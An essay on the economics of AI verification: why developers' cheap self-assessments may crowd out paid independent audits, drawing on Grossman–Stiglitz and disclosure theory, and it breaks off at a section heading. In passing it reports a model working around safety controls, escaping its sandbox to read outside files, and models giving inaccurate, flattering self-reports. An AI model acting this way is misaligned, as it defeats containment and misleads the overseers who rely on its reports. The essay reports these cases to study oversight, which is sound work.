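# Who pays for independent checks on AI when developers' own assessments are cheap and trusted

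## Self-assessment, independent verification and who pays for each today

Independent verification of artificial intelligence is a check of a developer's claims or systems by a body that the developer does not own or govern. Self-assessment is any test or risk report that a developer makes of its own model, including tests that AI systems run. Both matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Customers, insurers and governments can rarely find out for themselves what these models can do or whether their safeguards work, so they rely on reports from others.

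That report is usually a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in it in-house. A developer pays for such tests as part of the cost of bringing a model to market. Outside checks are expensive, and once someone publishes the results, people who paid nothing can use them. If developers' own assessments are cheap and trusted, it is unclear who still has a reason to pay for an independent one.

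### Three kinds of self-assessment

The most familiar kind of self-assessment is a test that a developer's employees design, run and interpret. Some of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Some relies more on expert judgement. Drawing partly on human-run evaluations, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Employees also see records that outsiders ordinarily do not, such as logs of a model's use inside the company. Using such logs, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored.

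In the second kind, AI systems run the tests and grade the results. Anthropic's main example is its automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, describes how Anthropic used the procedure on an earlier model. People write roughly 1,150 descriptions of scenarios in which a model might misbehave, and an investigator model plays them out in 2,300 sessions. It writes the target model's standing instructions, plays the user, invents the results of any software tools the target calls, and can rewind a conversation to try another line. A separate judge model scores the target on about 30 dimensions, including honesty and safety. Anthropic also has Claude review the whole alignment assessment, and prints the review in the system card.

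Anthropic reports that simulation has limits. One automated test measured whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. A version of the model without safeguards scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test was no longer hard enough to distinguish strong models from one another and because the people being persuaded were simulated.

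A model self-report, in which someone asks the model about its own abilities, behaviour or aims, is cheaper still. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) tested how accurate such answers are. He recorded how models behaved across nine evaluations, asked each model to predict its own rates of behaviour, and compared the predictions with the record. The correlation was +0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test items raised it to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a slightly higher correlation, +0.28. So the models seem to have been applying a general theory of AI assistants to themselves. Asking in the first person did make the answers more flattering. Blandfort tested conduct, such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure, and models might describe their skills more accurately. When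 Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its own circumstances, the concern that came up most often in the answers was that the model might be answering positively only because of its training.

A reader who trusts a system card is trusting some numbers from experts, some from a model that graded another model, and a few from the model under test.

### What outsiders do

An evaluator is an organisation or person that does independent verification. The work divides roughly into running new tests, reviewing a developer's existing evidence, and auditing the developer's practices against a standard.

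Most people picture independent verification as new tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside teams applied their own methods to GPT-5 before its release. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measured the length of tasks the model could complete on its own, and OpenAI used a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Governments also do this work. The UK's AI Security Institute describes designing and running its own evaluations of dangerous capabilities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

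Reviewing a developer's evidence makes sense when repeating the experiment would be impractical. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model into a biological or cyber threat. Testing this required large-scale retraining for harm, using infrastructure that few organisations outside the big developers have. OpenAI did the retraining itself and shared its methods and results over several weeks with outside assessors, who recommended changes. It adopted some of these and published its reasons for rejecting the others. A much lighter form of review needs no access at all. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares one card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and checkable they were. This kind of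 review can identify unsupported claims but is unlikely to show that a reported number is false.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits in general as systematic examinations of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The paper uses "verification" more narrowly than is common, for confirming a single claim such as the amount of computing used in training, and "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or company. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally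 infeasible for now.

All of this work depends on what the developer lets outsiders see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that until recently evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fell short of that commitment.

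### Why one is cheap and the other costly

A developer that tests its own model already has the model, the computers and the staff, and needs no contract or outside permission. AI has now removed much of the labour as well. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) puts the cost of one automated test run of a chat agent at $0.17, compared with an estimated $1,080 for two human raters. The estimate assumes 108 conversations, 15 minutes per conversation for each rater and a wage of $20 an hour.

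Answering the most important questions about frontier models often requires people with rare skills, such as virologists, who cost more than $20 an hour, or a large number of people without those skills. The best-documented example is a trial that the research group Active Site ran in 2025, which one of its organisers described in a post for METR (2026). The team randomly assigned 153 novices to use either a language model and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

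The trial this money paid for found signs that AI helped novices with individual steps, but no significant effect on completing the core tasks from end to end. A reader of benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of test tasks) might have expected AI to help novices much more in the lab, because earlier in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The organiser is cautious about the trial's result, partly because participants may have used the models badly, and 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. Still, the result led several experts to lower their estimates of the risk, which the written test could not have done.

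The organiser sees the shortage of skilled people, above all good operations managers, as a bigger obstacle than money. Two leading biology benchmarks cost in the same range, an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Time is also short. Developers typically leave days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) similarly attributes the dominance of tests without human participants to the ethics approval, recruitment and coordination that studies with participants need before they produce any data.

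An AI's test score often means little until someone has measured how well people do on the same tasks, even when the AI works alone. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, includes 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. Those attempts could take up to 568 hours of expert time, not counting any time spent testing models.

Independent evaluators also have to pay for computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers spent about $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine models on nine benchmarks. That paid for only one run of each combination, which is weak evidence. On a customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all of eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. That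 is negligible for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training, but a university group may have to give up the study.

Some tests need materials that are expensive and hard to buy. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Testers also face restrictions on their access to models. OpenAI has assessors sign confidentiality agreements and imposes strict security on more sensitive access, such as access to versions of a model without safeguards. Testers told Axios that they often share a single capped connection, and that some of them now get days with a model where they used to get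 weeks.

### A published finding as a public good

An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it in the system card. Any company that lets the model act on its computers can now check its own sandbox for similar flaws, and insurers pricing the risk and rival developers can use the finding too. Economists would call the finding a public good, because one reader's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude readers who paid nothing. They call using such a good when someone else paid for it free-riding. This incident was mild, but a finding that a model was too dangerous to use would spread in the same way and be worth far more to people who had not helped pay for the check.

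Suppose a test costs $1.9 million, as the Active Site trial did, and each of twenty insurers would save $200,000 by knowing the result. Together they would save $4 million, more than twice the cost. But an insurer that paid alone would lose $1.7 million, and each does best if another pays. Quite possibly, then, nobody will fund the test even though it is worth doing.

A finding becomes a public good only when it is published, and until then very few people have access to it. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the meantime, the developer can act on the finding. Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then fixed. The developer benefits first, which gives it some reason to pay for a check that others will later use for free.

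Partial publication also leads to duplicated spending. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist each paying for overlapping runs of the same tests, because the earlier payers released a single accuracy figure and kept private the detailed records that the next team could have built on.

### Who pays now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is the broadest count of who carries out AI evaluations and who funds them. It traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that carried them out and to those organisations' funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves roughly 166 done by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same few outside organisations recur across developers, and some take money from the developers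 they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these organisations, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. The map omits outside tests that no card mentions and in-house tests that developers kept to themselves, so the true internal share could be higher or lower than 68%. The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to spending, because a year-long trial and an overnight automated run each count as one. The line between inside and outside is not always clear either. A developer can run an outsider's benchmark on its own machines, and Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developing a test and conducting it sometimes blur together. The map still shows that outside evaluation is limited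 and depends on few sources of money.

Developers directly provide some of the money for independent checks. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as fees or as free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. A developer-pays arrangement, in which the assessed company hires and pays its evaluator, is the counterpart of issuer-pays in bond rating. Illinois law requires a version of this arrangement. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the act.

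Philanthropy has covered much of the rest, but an article in Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and too small to support a growing field. The article proposes that frontier developers pay into a common assessment fund. This would be a form of pooled funding, in which a body that no single developer controls collects money from many payers and distributes it to evaluators.

People disagree about whether independent verification will survive and who should pay for it. Some expect it to collapse, because once people trust cheap self-assessments, nobody gains enough from a costly independent check to pay for it. Others expect some checks to remain worth buying as a deterrent, because developers report honestly only while an outsider might catch them out. On funding, some argue that developers should pay, since they create the risk, control the access and profit from the trust that a good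 result brings. Supporters of collective funding answer that a result everyone can use needs money from many payers, and that an evaluator who depends on the company under test cannot be fully independent.

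## The case that trusted self-assessment removes the reason to pay for verification

The pessimistic view of independent verification draws on financial economics. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a price cannot reflect everything traders paid to find out about an asset, because nobody would pay for research if they could read the findings off the price for free. If a trusted system card corresponds to the price and an independent audit to the research, the same reasoning seems to predict that evaluators will run out of customers. Only some of this reasoning carries over to AI, and how much depends on the details of Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

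### Informed traders and a leaky price

Traders in the model can hold a safe asset or a risky one. The risky asset pays u = θ + ε. A trader can learn θ in advance by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. The traders differ only in whether they have paid. Those who have not paid see only the price, but they have watched the market long enough to know how prices and payoffs usually move together.

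When θ is high, the informed traders buy and push the price up. An uninformed trader who sees a high price can infer that someone has probably had good news, so the price reveals some of what the informed traders paid to learn. But the asset's supply also varies randomly, which economists call noise, and uninformed traders cannot observe it. A high price may therefore only mean that little of the asset was for sale.

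Grossman and Stiglitz show that watching the price is equivalent to watching

θ − (a × Var(ε) / λ) × (x − average x)

where a is the traders' aversion to risk, λ is the share of them who are informed, x is the supply and Var stands for variance, a measure of how far a quantity tends to stray from its average. Everything after the first θ is error. The error shrinks as λ grows, so each extra informed trader makes the price a better guide for people who paid nothing. It also leaves the informed with less to gain from trading against them. Traders therefore switch between the two groups until both are equally well off.

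Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove this in general, so they worked out a case in which all the random quantities are normally distributed and a trader's appetite for a given gamble does not depend on wealth (constant absolute risk aversion). In that case the two groups are equally well off when

exp(2ac) = Var(u | price) / Var(u | information)

with c counted in end-of-period money. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the price, and the bottom is what remains for someone who has paid. The more the information costs, the wider this gap has to be before anyone will pay.

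If ac = 0.1, the left side is exp(0.2), or about 1.22, so in equilibrium a trader who relies on the price faces about 22% more variance than one who did the research. If the research cuts the variance of the payoff from 1 to 0.2, traders who rely on the price face a variance of about 0.244, so the price gives them roughly 94% of the reduction they would have got from the research. The remaining 6% is enough to keep the researchers paying. If nobody else had the information, a trader would be willing to pay eight times as much for it.

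In this model, more noise makes the price less informative at first, which raises the return to research, so more traders pay for it until the price is exactly as informative as before. In the example, if a is 1 and supply per trader has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 46% of traders pay for information. With half that standard deviation, only 23% pay, and the price is equally informative.

### What happens without noise

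Without any noise, the price reveals θ as soon as anyone trades on it. Each trader who pays for research is too small to affect what the price reveals, so each could trade just as well by reading the price and save the cost of the research. They all cancel. But once nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing, and information that costs 0.1 is worth 0.8. Someone will want to buy it, and the price will reveal it again. The market has no equilibrium because, whatever share of traders is informed, including zero, some traders would want to switch.

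This depends on the information being affordable. If it costs more than even the first buyer would gain, nobody buys it, and that is an equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz also point out that as noise shrinks, traders' beliefs converge and they have less reason to trade, so a market that costs something to run would probably close before the breakdown.

"On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" ends with a caveat that matters for AI. The paper shows that spreading information efficiently conflicts with the incentive to acquire it, but it doesn't address the social benefits of information. A low private return on research therefore doesn't prove that society has too little of it.

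### Replies to the paradox

The standard solution is to keep noise in the model. Some people trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, and their orders partly hide what informed traders know, so research still earns something. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026) traces this solution from Hellwig (1980) and Diamond and Verrecchia (1981), through Kyle's (1985) model of trading, to current textbooks. Its weakness is that the noise comes from outside the model, and nobody explains who these traders are or why they keep losing money.

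Breugem argues that private information can be worth having even in a market without noise. Consider an asset that will pay either 1 or 0, and three equally rich traders with logarithmic utility, who worry less about losing a given sum the richer they are. Before they learn anything from the price, their trading sets it at the average of their probabilities. If each has private evidence pointing to a 65% chance of a payout, the price is 0.65. If two know nothing and stay at 50% while the third has strong evidence and is at 95%, the price is again 0.65. Combining the three traders' evidence would put the chance at about 86% in the first case and 95% in the second, but someone who sees only the price cannot tell the cases apart. Breugem finds numerically that part of this ambiguity survives after traders have learned what they can from the price, so private information keeps its value. He also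 proves that the ambiguity vanishes only under constant absolute risk aversion, which Grossman and Stiglitz assumed. On this account, their paradox results largely from an assumption that is mathematically convenient.

Each of these replies explains why a price reveals only part of what informed traders know, so that research is still worth paying for. They offer less reassurance about AI audits, because a published audit states its finding directly. Anyone who reads "the model escaped its sandbox" knows as much as the person who paid to find out, whatever their attitude to risk.

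### The argument applied to AI

Suppose an insurer is deciding what to charge a company that wants a new model to run part of its business. The insurer can read the developer's system card for free. If it trusts the card, little uncertainty remains for an audit to remove, but the price of the audit has not fallen to match. Automation also lets the developer add tests to the card at little expense, which may make the card more convincing whether or not it becomes more accurate. Evaluators can therefore lose their income even if nobody lies and each reader makes a sensible decision given what they believe.

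A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Statisticians measure the quality of a report by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. When reports have unrelated errors, their precisions add. Suppose the insurer's initial uncertainty about how dangerous the model is has a variance of 1, and so a precision of 1, and an audit has a precision of 4.

| Precision the insurer credits to the self-report | Variance before the audit | Variance after the audit | Reduction |
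|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.024 |

The same audit removes 25 times less uncertainty when the insurer already trusts the developer.

The insurer's demand for an audit depends on how precise it believes the report is, so misplaced trust removes that demand just when an audit would be most useful. Suppose the insurer believes the report's precision is 10 when it is really 0.25. It will let the report determine ten elevenths of its estimate and expect an average squared error of 0.09. The actual error will be about 3.3, compared with 1 if it had ignored the report. An audit would bring the error down to 1.8, even if the insurer still gave the report far too much weight. But the insurer expects the audit to reduce the error by only 0.024, rather than about 1.5, so it declines to buy one. A report that always errs towards safety does similar harm if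 readers do not know about the bias.

If the report has a precision of 10, very little is lost when the audits stop. The argument is alarming only where people trust the report more than its accuracy justifies.

Even then, some demand can remain. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, what a trader will pay for an audit depends on the ratio of the variances before and after it, because a trader who is more certain can place a larger bet. By that measure, the trusted report cuts the audit's value by 78%. The cut is 96% for a buyer who cares about the absolute reduction in variance, and an insurer with a fixed amount at stake is probably closer to this case. A trader facing a cost of ac = 0.1 would still buy the audit, and would stop only if they believed the self-report had a precision above about 17. Trust lowers the return on verification by either measure, and whether anyone still pays depends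 on how much the check costs.

### Free-riding, displacement and two kinds of collapse

The model closely fits free-riding on published audits. The audit's sponsor corresponds to the informed trader, and publication leaks what the sponsor paid to learn. Confidentiality agreements, delays and partial publication correspond to noise because they limit that leak. A sponsor who hears the result months early, or who sees the detailed records behind a headline figure, keeps an advantage worth paying for. This is a problem for anyone who wants verification to serve the public, because publishing everything at once makes an audit most useful but also does the most to remove the private reason for buying one.

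The model fits audits imperfectly because its traders are all too small to affect the outcome, while some buyers of audits are large. None of the twenty insurers in the earlier example would pay for the $1.9 million test alone, but an insurer that stood to save $2 million would buy it whatever the others did. Free-riding should therefore lead to too few checks, especially where many people each benefit a little, but not to none.

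The comparison with market prices fits much less well when self-reports displace independent checks. A price is informative only because some traders have paid for research. If they stop, the price becomes a poor guide, research becomes valuable again and somebody resumes it. A self-report comes from the developer being judged, which can keep producing it however few outsiders are checking. If every audit stopped, the next system card could be just as long and confident. Readers who trusted the last one would have no new reason to pay for a check, unless they suspected that the threat of audits had been keeping the developer honest.

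So "collapse" can mean two things. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, it means that no outcome is stable, because whenever nobody is paying for verification, somebody soon wants to. Such a market might swing between bursts of auditing and cutbacks. With displacement, collapse means a stable outcome in which nobody pays, and this can last as long as the trust does. Auditing would decline quietly until an accident or a scandal ended the decline.

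The quiet decline is the more worrying possibility, but Grossman and Stiglitz did not prove that it happens. For displacement to last, readers must keep trusting reports after the reasons for trusting them have gone, which their model rules out. Their traders know how reliable the price is and adjust when its reliability changes. Readers like that would trust an unchecked card less, until checking was worth paying for again. Lasting misplaced trust is plausible for many customers, who rarely see an accident and have few other ways to learn that a card was wrong, but less plausible for a large insurer with its own claims data.

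An audit may also rely on the same evidence as the self-report. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, suggests that outsiders should generate only a fairly small part of the facts behind a risk analysis, with the company reporting the rest. An auditor who works from the developer's data will repeat any errors in it, so the two precisions can't simply be added, and an audit that appears to have a precision of 4 may contribute much less. But the post also raises the possibility that assessors could turn private evidence into conclusions they can share. An audit based on records the developer will never publish gives readers information that no system card can contain, so trust in the card is less of a substitute for it.

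### What happened when company reports became free

*Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) offers a closer parallel to displacement than the 1980 model. It describes a market in which investors can buy a rough signal early or a checked version later. The rough signal is either correct or pure noise, and only the check shows which. When the rough signal becomes cheaper, more people trade on it and the price moves before the checked version arrives. Investors who pay for the check then have little left to profit from if the signal was correct, but if it was noise, they can profit from knowing that the price is wrong.

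Cheap rough signals reduce demand for the checked version only when they are fairly reliable. Below a certain reliability, which in the model is always less than one half, they increase demand because investors who buy the checked version know how often the rough signal fails and can bet against people who believed it. For AI, this suggests that the natural buyer of an audit is a sceptic with money at stake, such as an investor who can sell the developer's shares or an insurer who can refuse coverage. Replacing audits with developers' own assessments is most dangerous where sceptics cannot make such a bet, as with a hospital or a ministry that only wants to use the model safely.

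Dugast and Foucault have since qualified their result. In *Equilibrium data mining and data abundance* (2025), they find that abundant new data can make investors search less hard for precise signals, but that prices still become more informative overall because the best available signals improve. The public is therefore not necessarily worse informed when investors put less effort into research.

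Something like a natural experiment took place between 1993 and 1996, when the US securities regulator moved company filings in stages onto EDGAR, a free online system. Before that, investors had to wait for reports in the post, visit one of a few reading rooms or follow the news. The filings are companies' accounts of themselves, so they resemble system cards more than prices do. In *More is Less*, Bird, Karolyi and colleagues (2021) tested whether free filings discouraged outsiders from looking for facts the companies did not already have. They reasoned that managers let their share price guide investment when they learn something new from it. After a firm's filings went online, the link between its investment and its market value (relative to the cost of its assets) weakened by 36.9%. The effect came mainly from heavily traded shares, where investors can hide their trades and so have most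 to gain from private research.

Gao, Huang and Goldstein (2020), in *Informing the Market*, used the same staged rollout and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that outsiders produced more information and that individual investors' trades became better at predicting returns, especially trades by people with internet access.

The two results may be compatible, since the studies measured different things. Investors who read filings more carefully would predict returns better, even if they also stopped visiting factories and calling suppliers, but managers learn little from a share price that reflects their own filings. If AI follows the same pattern, long and detailed system cards would lead to more outside commentary on those cards and fewer new tests. Losing independent research would matter more for AI than it did when free access to EDGAR displaced it, because the law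 already required an audit of the annual accounts in the filings, while most system cards are not subject to any compulsory check.

### Recent work on AI and the production of information

Economists have begun to apply the paradox to AI. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who share the same public records but each hold an imperfect private clue, such as word from a supplier that orders are strong. As their algorithms extract more from the public records, the private clue changes their forecasts less, so they trade on it less and less of it reaches the price. In one version of the model, the precision with which the price reflects private news fell from 2.47 before advanced AI to 2.26 when it arrived and 2.07 after investors retrained their algorithms.

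People with weaker tools benefited at the same time, because the price now reflected some of the analysis they could not do. When Shimao ran markets with trained neural networks, wider use of advanced AI made the price 12.4% more useful to a forecaster with little computing power and 6.8% less useful to one with a lot. The gain from upgrading to the better algorithm fell by 44%. In Shimao's theory, the value of extra computing depends on how much it reveals beyond what the price already shows, which is another form of the Grossman–Stiglitz condition.

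Shimao also tested the idea on language models. Given the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings in 50 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol moved its forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did. The effect and the test were both small, but this is the kind of displacement the argument about AI depends on, in which a reader who has got more from public material gives less weight to a private finding. The analogy is imperfect because Shimao's investors came to rely more on public records by getting better at reading them, whereas a reader of system cards may simply have become more trusting.

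A falling return on verification can also be harmless. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a paper on designing markets for AI traders, repeats a point the economist Jack Hirshleifer made in 1971. Learning something shortly before everyone else would have learned it anyway can be very profitable but almost worthless to society, while uncovering what would otherwise stay hidden is valuable to society but may pay badly. Little is lost, then, if nobody pays for an outside test that reproduces next week's system card, but more is lost if nobody pays to test for something the developer has not looked for or would rather not publish.

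In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025), Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model news organisations that depend on visits from readers. AI systems answer readers' questions with material that those organisations paid to gather, so fewer readers visit the source. AI also spreads news faster, which lowers the value of finding it first, though it may also make news cheaper to gather. Information loses relevance over time, so if production falls far enough, society's stock of useful information shrinks.

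In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, the long-run stock of information falls gradually as AI diverts more attention, then collapses to zero past a certain point. With the numbers used in their charts, raising the diverted share from 20% to 40% lowers the stock from about 6.2 to 5.0. Slightly above 50%, the only steady state left is zero, because producers need existing knowledge to create more and there is no longer enough of it. They call this information collapse. The numbers are illustrative, so 50% is not an estimate of a real threshold. The mechanism could still apply to evaluators, whose methods depend on experienced staff. If a lack of funding breaks up a team, a later rise in demand may not bring it back.

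In their account, AI's mistakes currently prevent collapse, because users who cannot rely on its answers still go to the original sources. As the answers improve, fewer people do so, and AI need only be "good enough" at summarising for the incentive to fail. Believed precision has the same effect in the audit example. They also note that correcting false information is a public good, so people will do too little of it unless governments step in. An independent check that catches an error in a system card is one such correction.

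Joseph Stiglitz told *Fortune* that "AI processing garbage isn't a substitute for a single good research paper" (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade*). In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) suggest why low-quality material might crowd out good material. They assume that AI replaces labour in low-quality work but only assists it in high-quality work, so the cost of low-quality material falls sharply while good material stays expensive. AI evaluation has a similar cost gap between automated tests and trials with human participants, although cheaper tests are not necessarily worse.

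These models need some adjustment before they can tell us much about evaluators. In a published comment, *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, Li (2025) calls the result "a modern echo of the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox" but points out that news depends on attention more than science does, since scientists can live on grants and licences. Evaluators resemble the scientists. METR does not lose income when someone reads a chatbot's summary of its findings instead of visiting its website, but it would if its funders came to think that developers' own tests were sufficient. Li also notes that the model takes as given the share of readers who can tell truth from falsehood, and suggests making it depend on their cost of verification, with AI changing both that cost and the reliability of the check. That extension would be much closer to the choice a buyer of AI audits faces.

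Funding for information can also shift to different sources instead of disappearing. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that AI reduces the share of information's social value that its producers receive, which increases the need for government investment in open information. It also predicts that dominant firms will have stronger reasons to fund research that serves their own interests and to keep the results secret. Developers already run most of the evaluations in their system cards. If outside funding disappeared, total testing might even grow, but developers would choose the questions and decide which answers to release.

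## The case that verification survives because it keeps self-reports honest

In the displacement argument, a developer's own assessment and an independent audit are substitutes, so the more readers trust one, the less they will pay for the other. The rival view is that they are complements. People believe a system card because an outsider might check it and the developer would suffer if it were shown to be false. Tax offices accept most returns unchecked for much the same reason. If trust in system cards works this way, it won't last long after audits stop, so anyone who relies on the cards has a reason to keep some audits going. How strong that reason is depends on what an audit costs, what a developer gains by overstating safety, and how much of the benefit goes to whoever pays.

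### Why silence can count as bad news

The economics behind this view starts from a case in which checking costs nothing. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asks whether a seller without competitors can mislead buyers by keeping quiet. In his example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers know that the seller knows it. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because the seller guarantees every statement and anyone can count the apples afterwards.

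A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so, to get the full price. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will speak up too. The same reasoning applies to 98 apples, then 97, and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak. Buyers therefore assume that a silent seller has an empty box and that one who says "at least six apples" has exactly six.

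Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data but not falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

If this result held for AI, customers would assume the worst about a developer that left its biological-weapons tests out of a system card. Audits could be rare, as long as an audit would expose a false number. But the result depends on several conditions that system cards only partly meet.

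Verification can keep self-reports honest only if their claims are specific enough to check. Grossman points out that a doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but nobody can verify "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A benchmark score resembles the medical degree, while a developer's judgement that a model's overall risk is low is closer to the claim of being the best.

Buyers also have to be able to tell whether the seller is withholding anything. Milgrom assumes that they can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he calls this assumption extreme. Outsiders don't know which tests an AI developer ran in-house, so a developer that withholds a bad score looks the same to them as one that never ran the test.

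Grossman warns that his theorem also fails when disclosure has significant drawbacks. Publishing exactly how a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker, so even a careful developer has a reason to say little, and readers can't safely assume the worst when it does.

Readers also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. If a developer runs ten safety tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and reports the best three, those three will score about 82 on average, while all ten average 50. A reader who takes the three as typical will badly overrate the model. Milgrom's buyer knows that the other seven scored no higher than the worst one shown, and so judges correctly on average, though with less information than a full report would give.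 Longer reports don't necessarily solve this. Grossman worried that sellers facing a broad duty to disclose would publish so much that buyers could no longer judge quality from it.

Real readers are less suspicious than the ones in these models. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and influenced how much they withheld, so they seem to have correctly expected to benefit from withholding bad news. Most customers of AI developers rarely see an accident, so they get little of the feedback that might teach them to distrust a gap in a system card.

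When quality is too costly to describe or verify, Grossman suggests a warranty. A car maker can't easily prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Buyers assume that a seller offering less than full cover has something to hide, so in his model even a monopolist offers full cover. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate customers for any breach its model causes, and those customers would need an audit much less. But a warranty reassures only the people it would compensate, and only up to what the developer can afford, so it would do little for bystanders, or for anyone after a catastrophe. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more often.

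### Paying for a check that finds nothing

Checking is free in Grossman's and Milgrom's main results, so neither has to ask who pays for it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) makes it costly. In one reading of Townsend's model, an investor finances a project whose return only the owner can see. The owner is tempted to report a poor return and pay the investor less, and only a costly audit can establish the truth. Among contracts that fix in advance exactly when an audit happens, the best one resembles ordinary debt. The owner pays a fixed sum without an audit. If the owner reports a return too low to pay that sum, an audit always follows. Higher reports need no audit because the owner gains nothing by overstating the return.

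AI developers have the opposite incentive, because they gain by overstating safety. Auditors should therefore concentrate on reassuring reports and worry less about one that admits a serious danger.

Townsend then shows that random audits can leave both sides better off than guaranteed ones. If owners caught lying lose enough, a chance of an audit is enough to keep reports honest, and each skipped audit saves money. The harsher the punishment, the smaller that chance can be. He notes that government agencies already make the timing of bank audits somewhat random.

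Owners in this scheme always tell the truth, so audits only confirm their reports. The owner and investor have to agree on the odds of an audit beforehand, because after receiving the report the investor would see no reason to go through with one. Most people who rely on system cards have no such agreement. They read the card and then decide whether a check is worth the money, a decision economists model as an inspection game.

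### An inspection game with numbers

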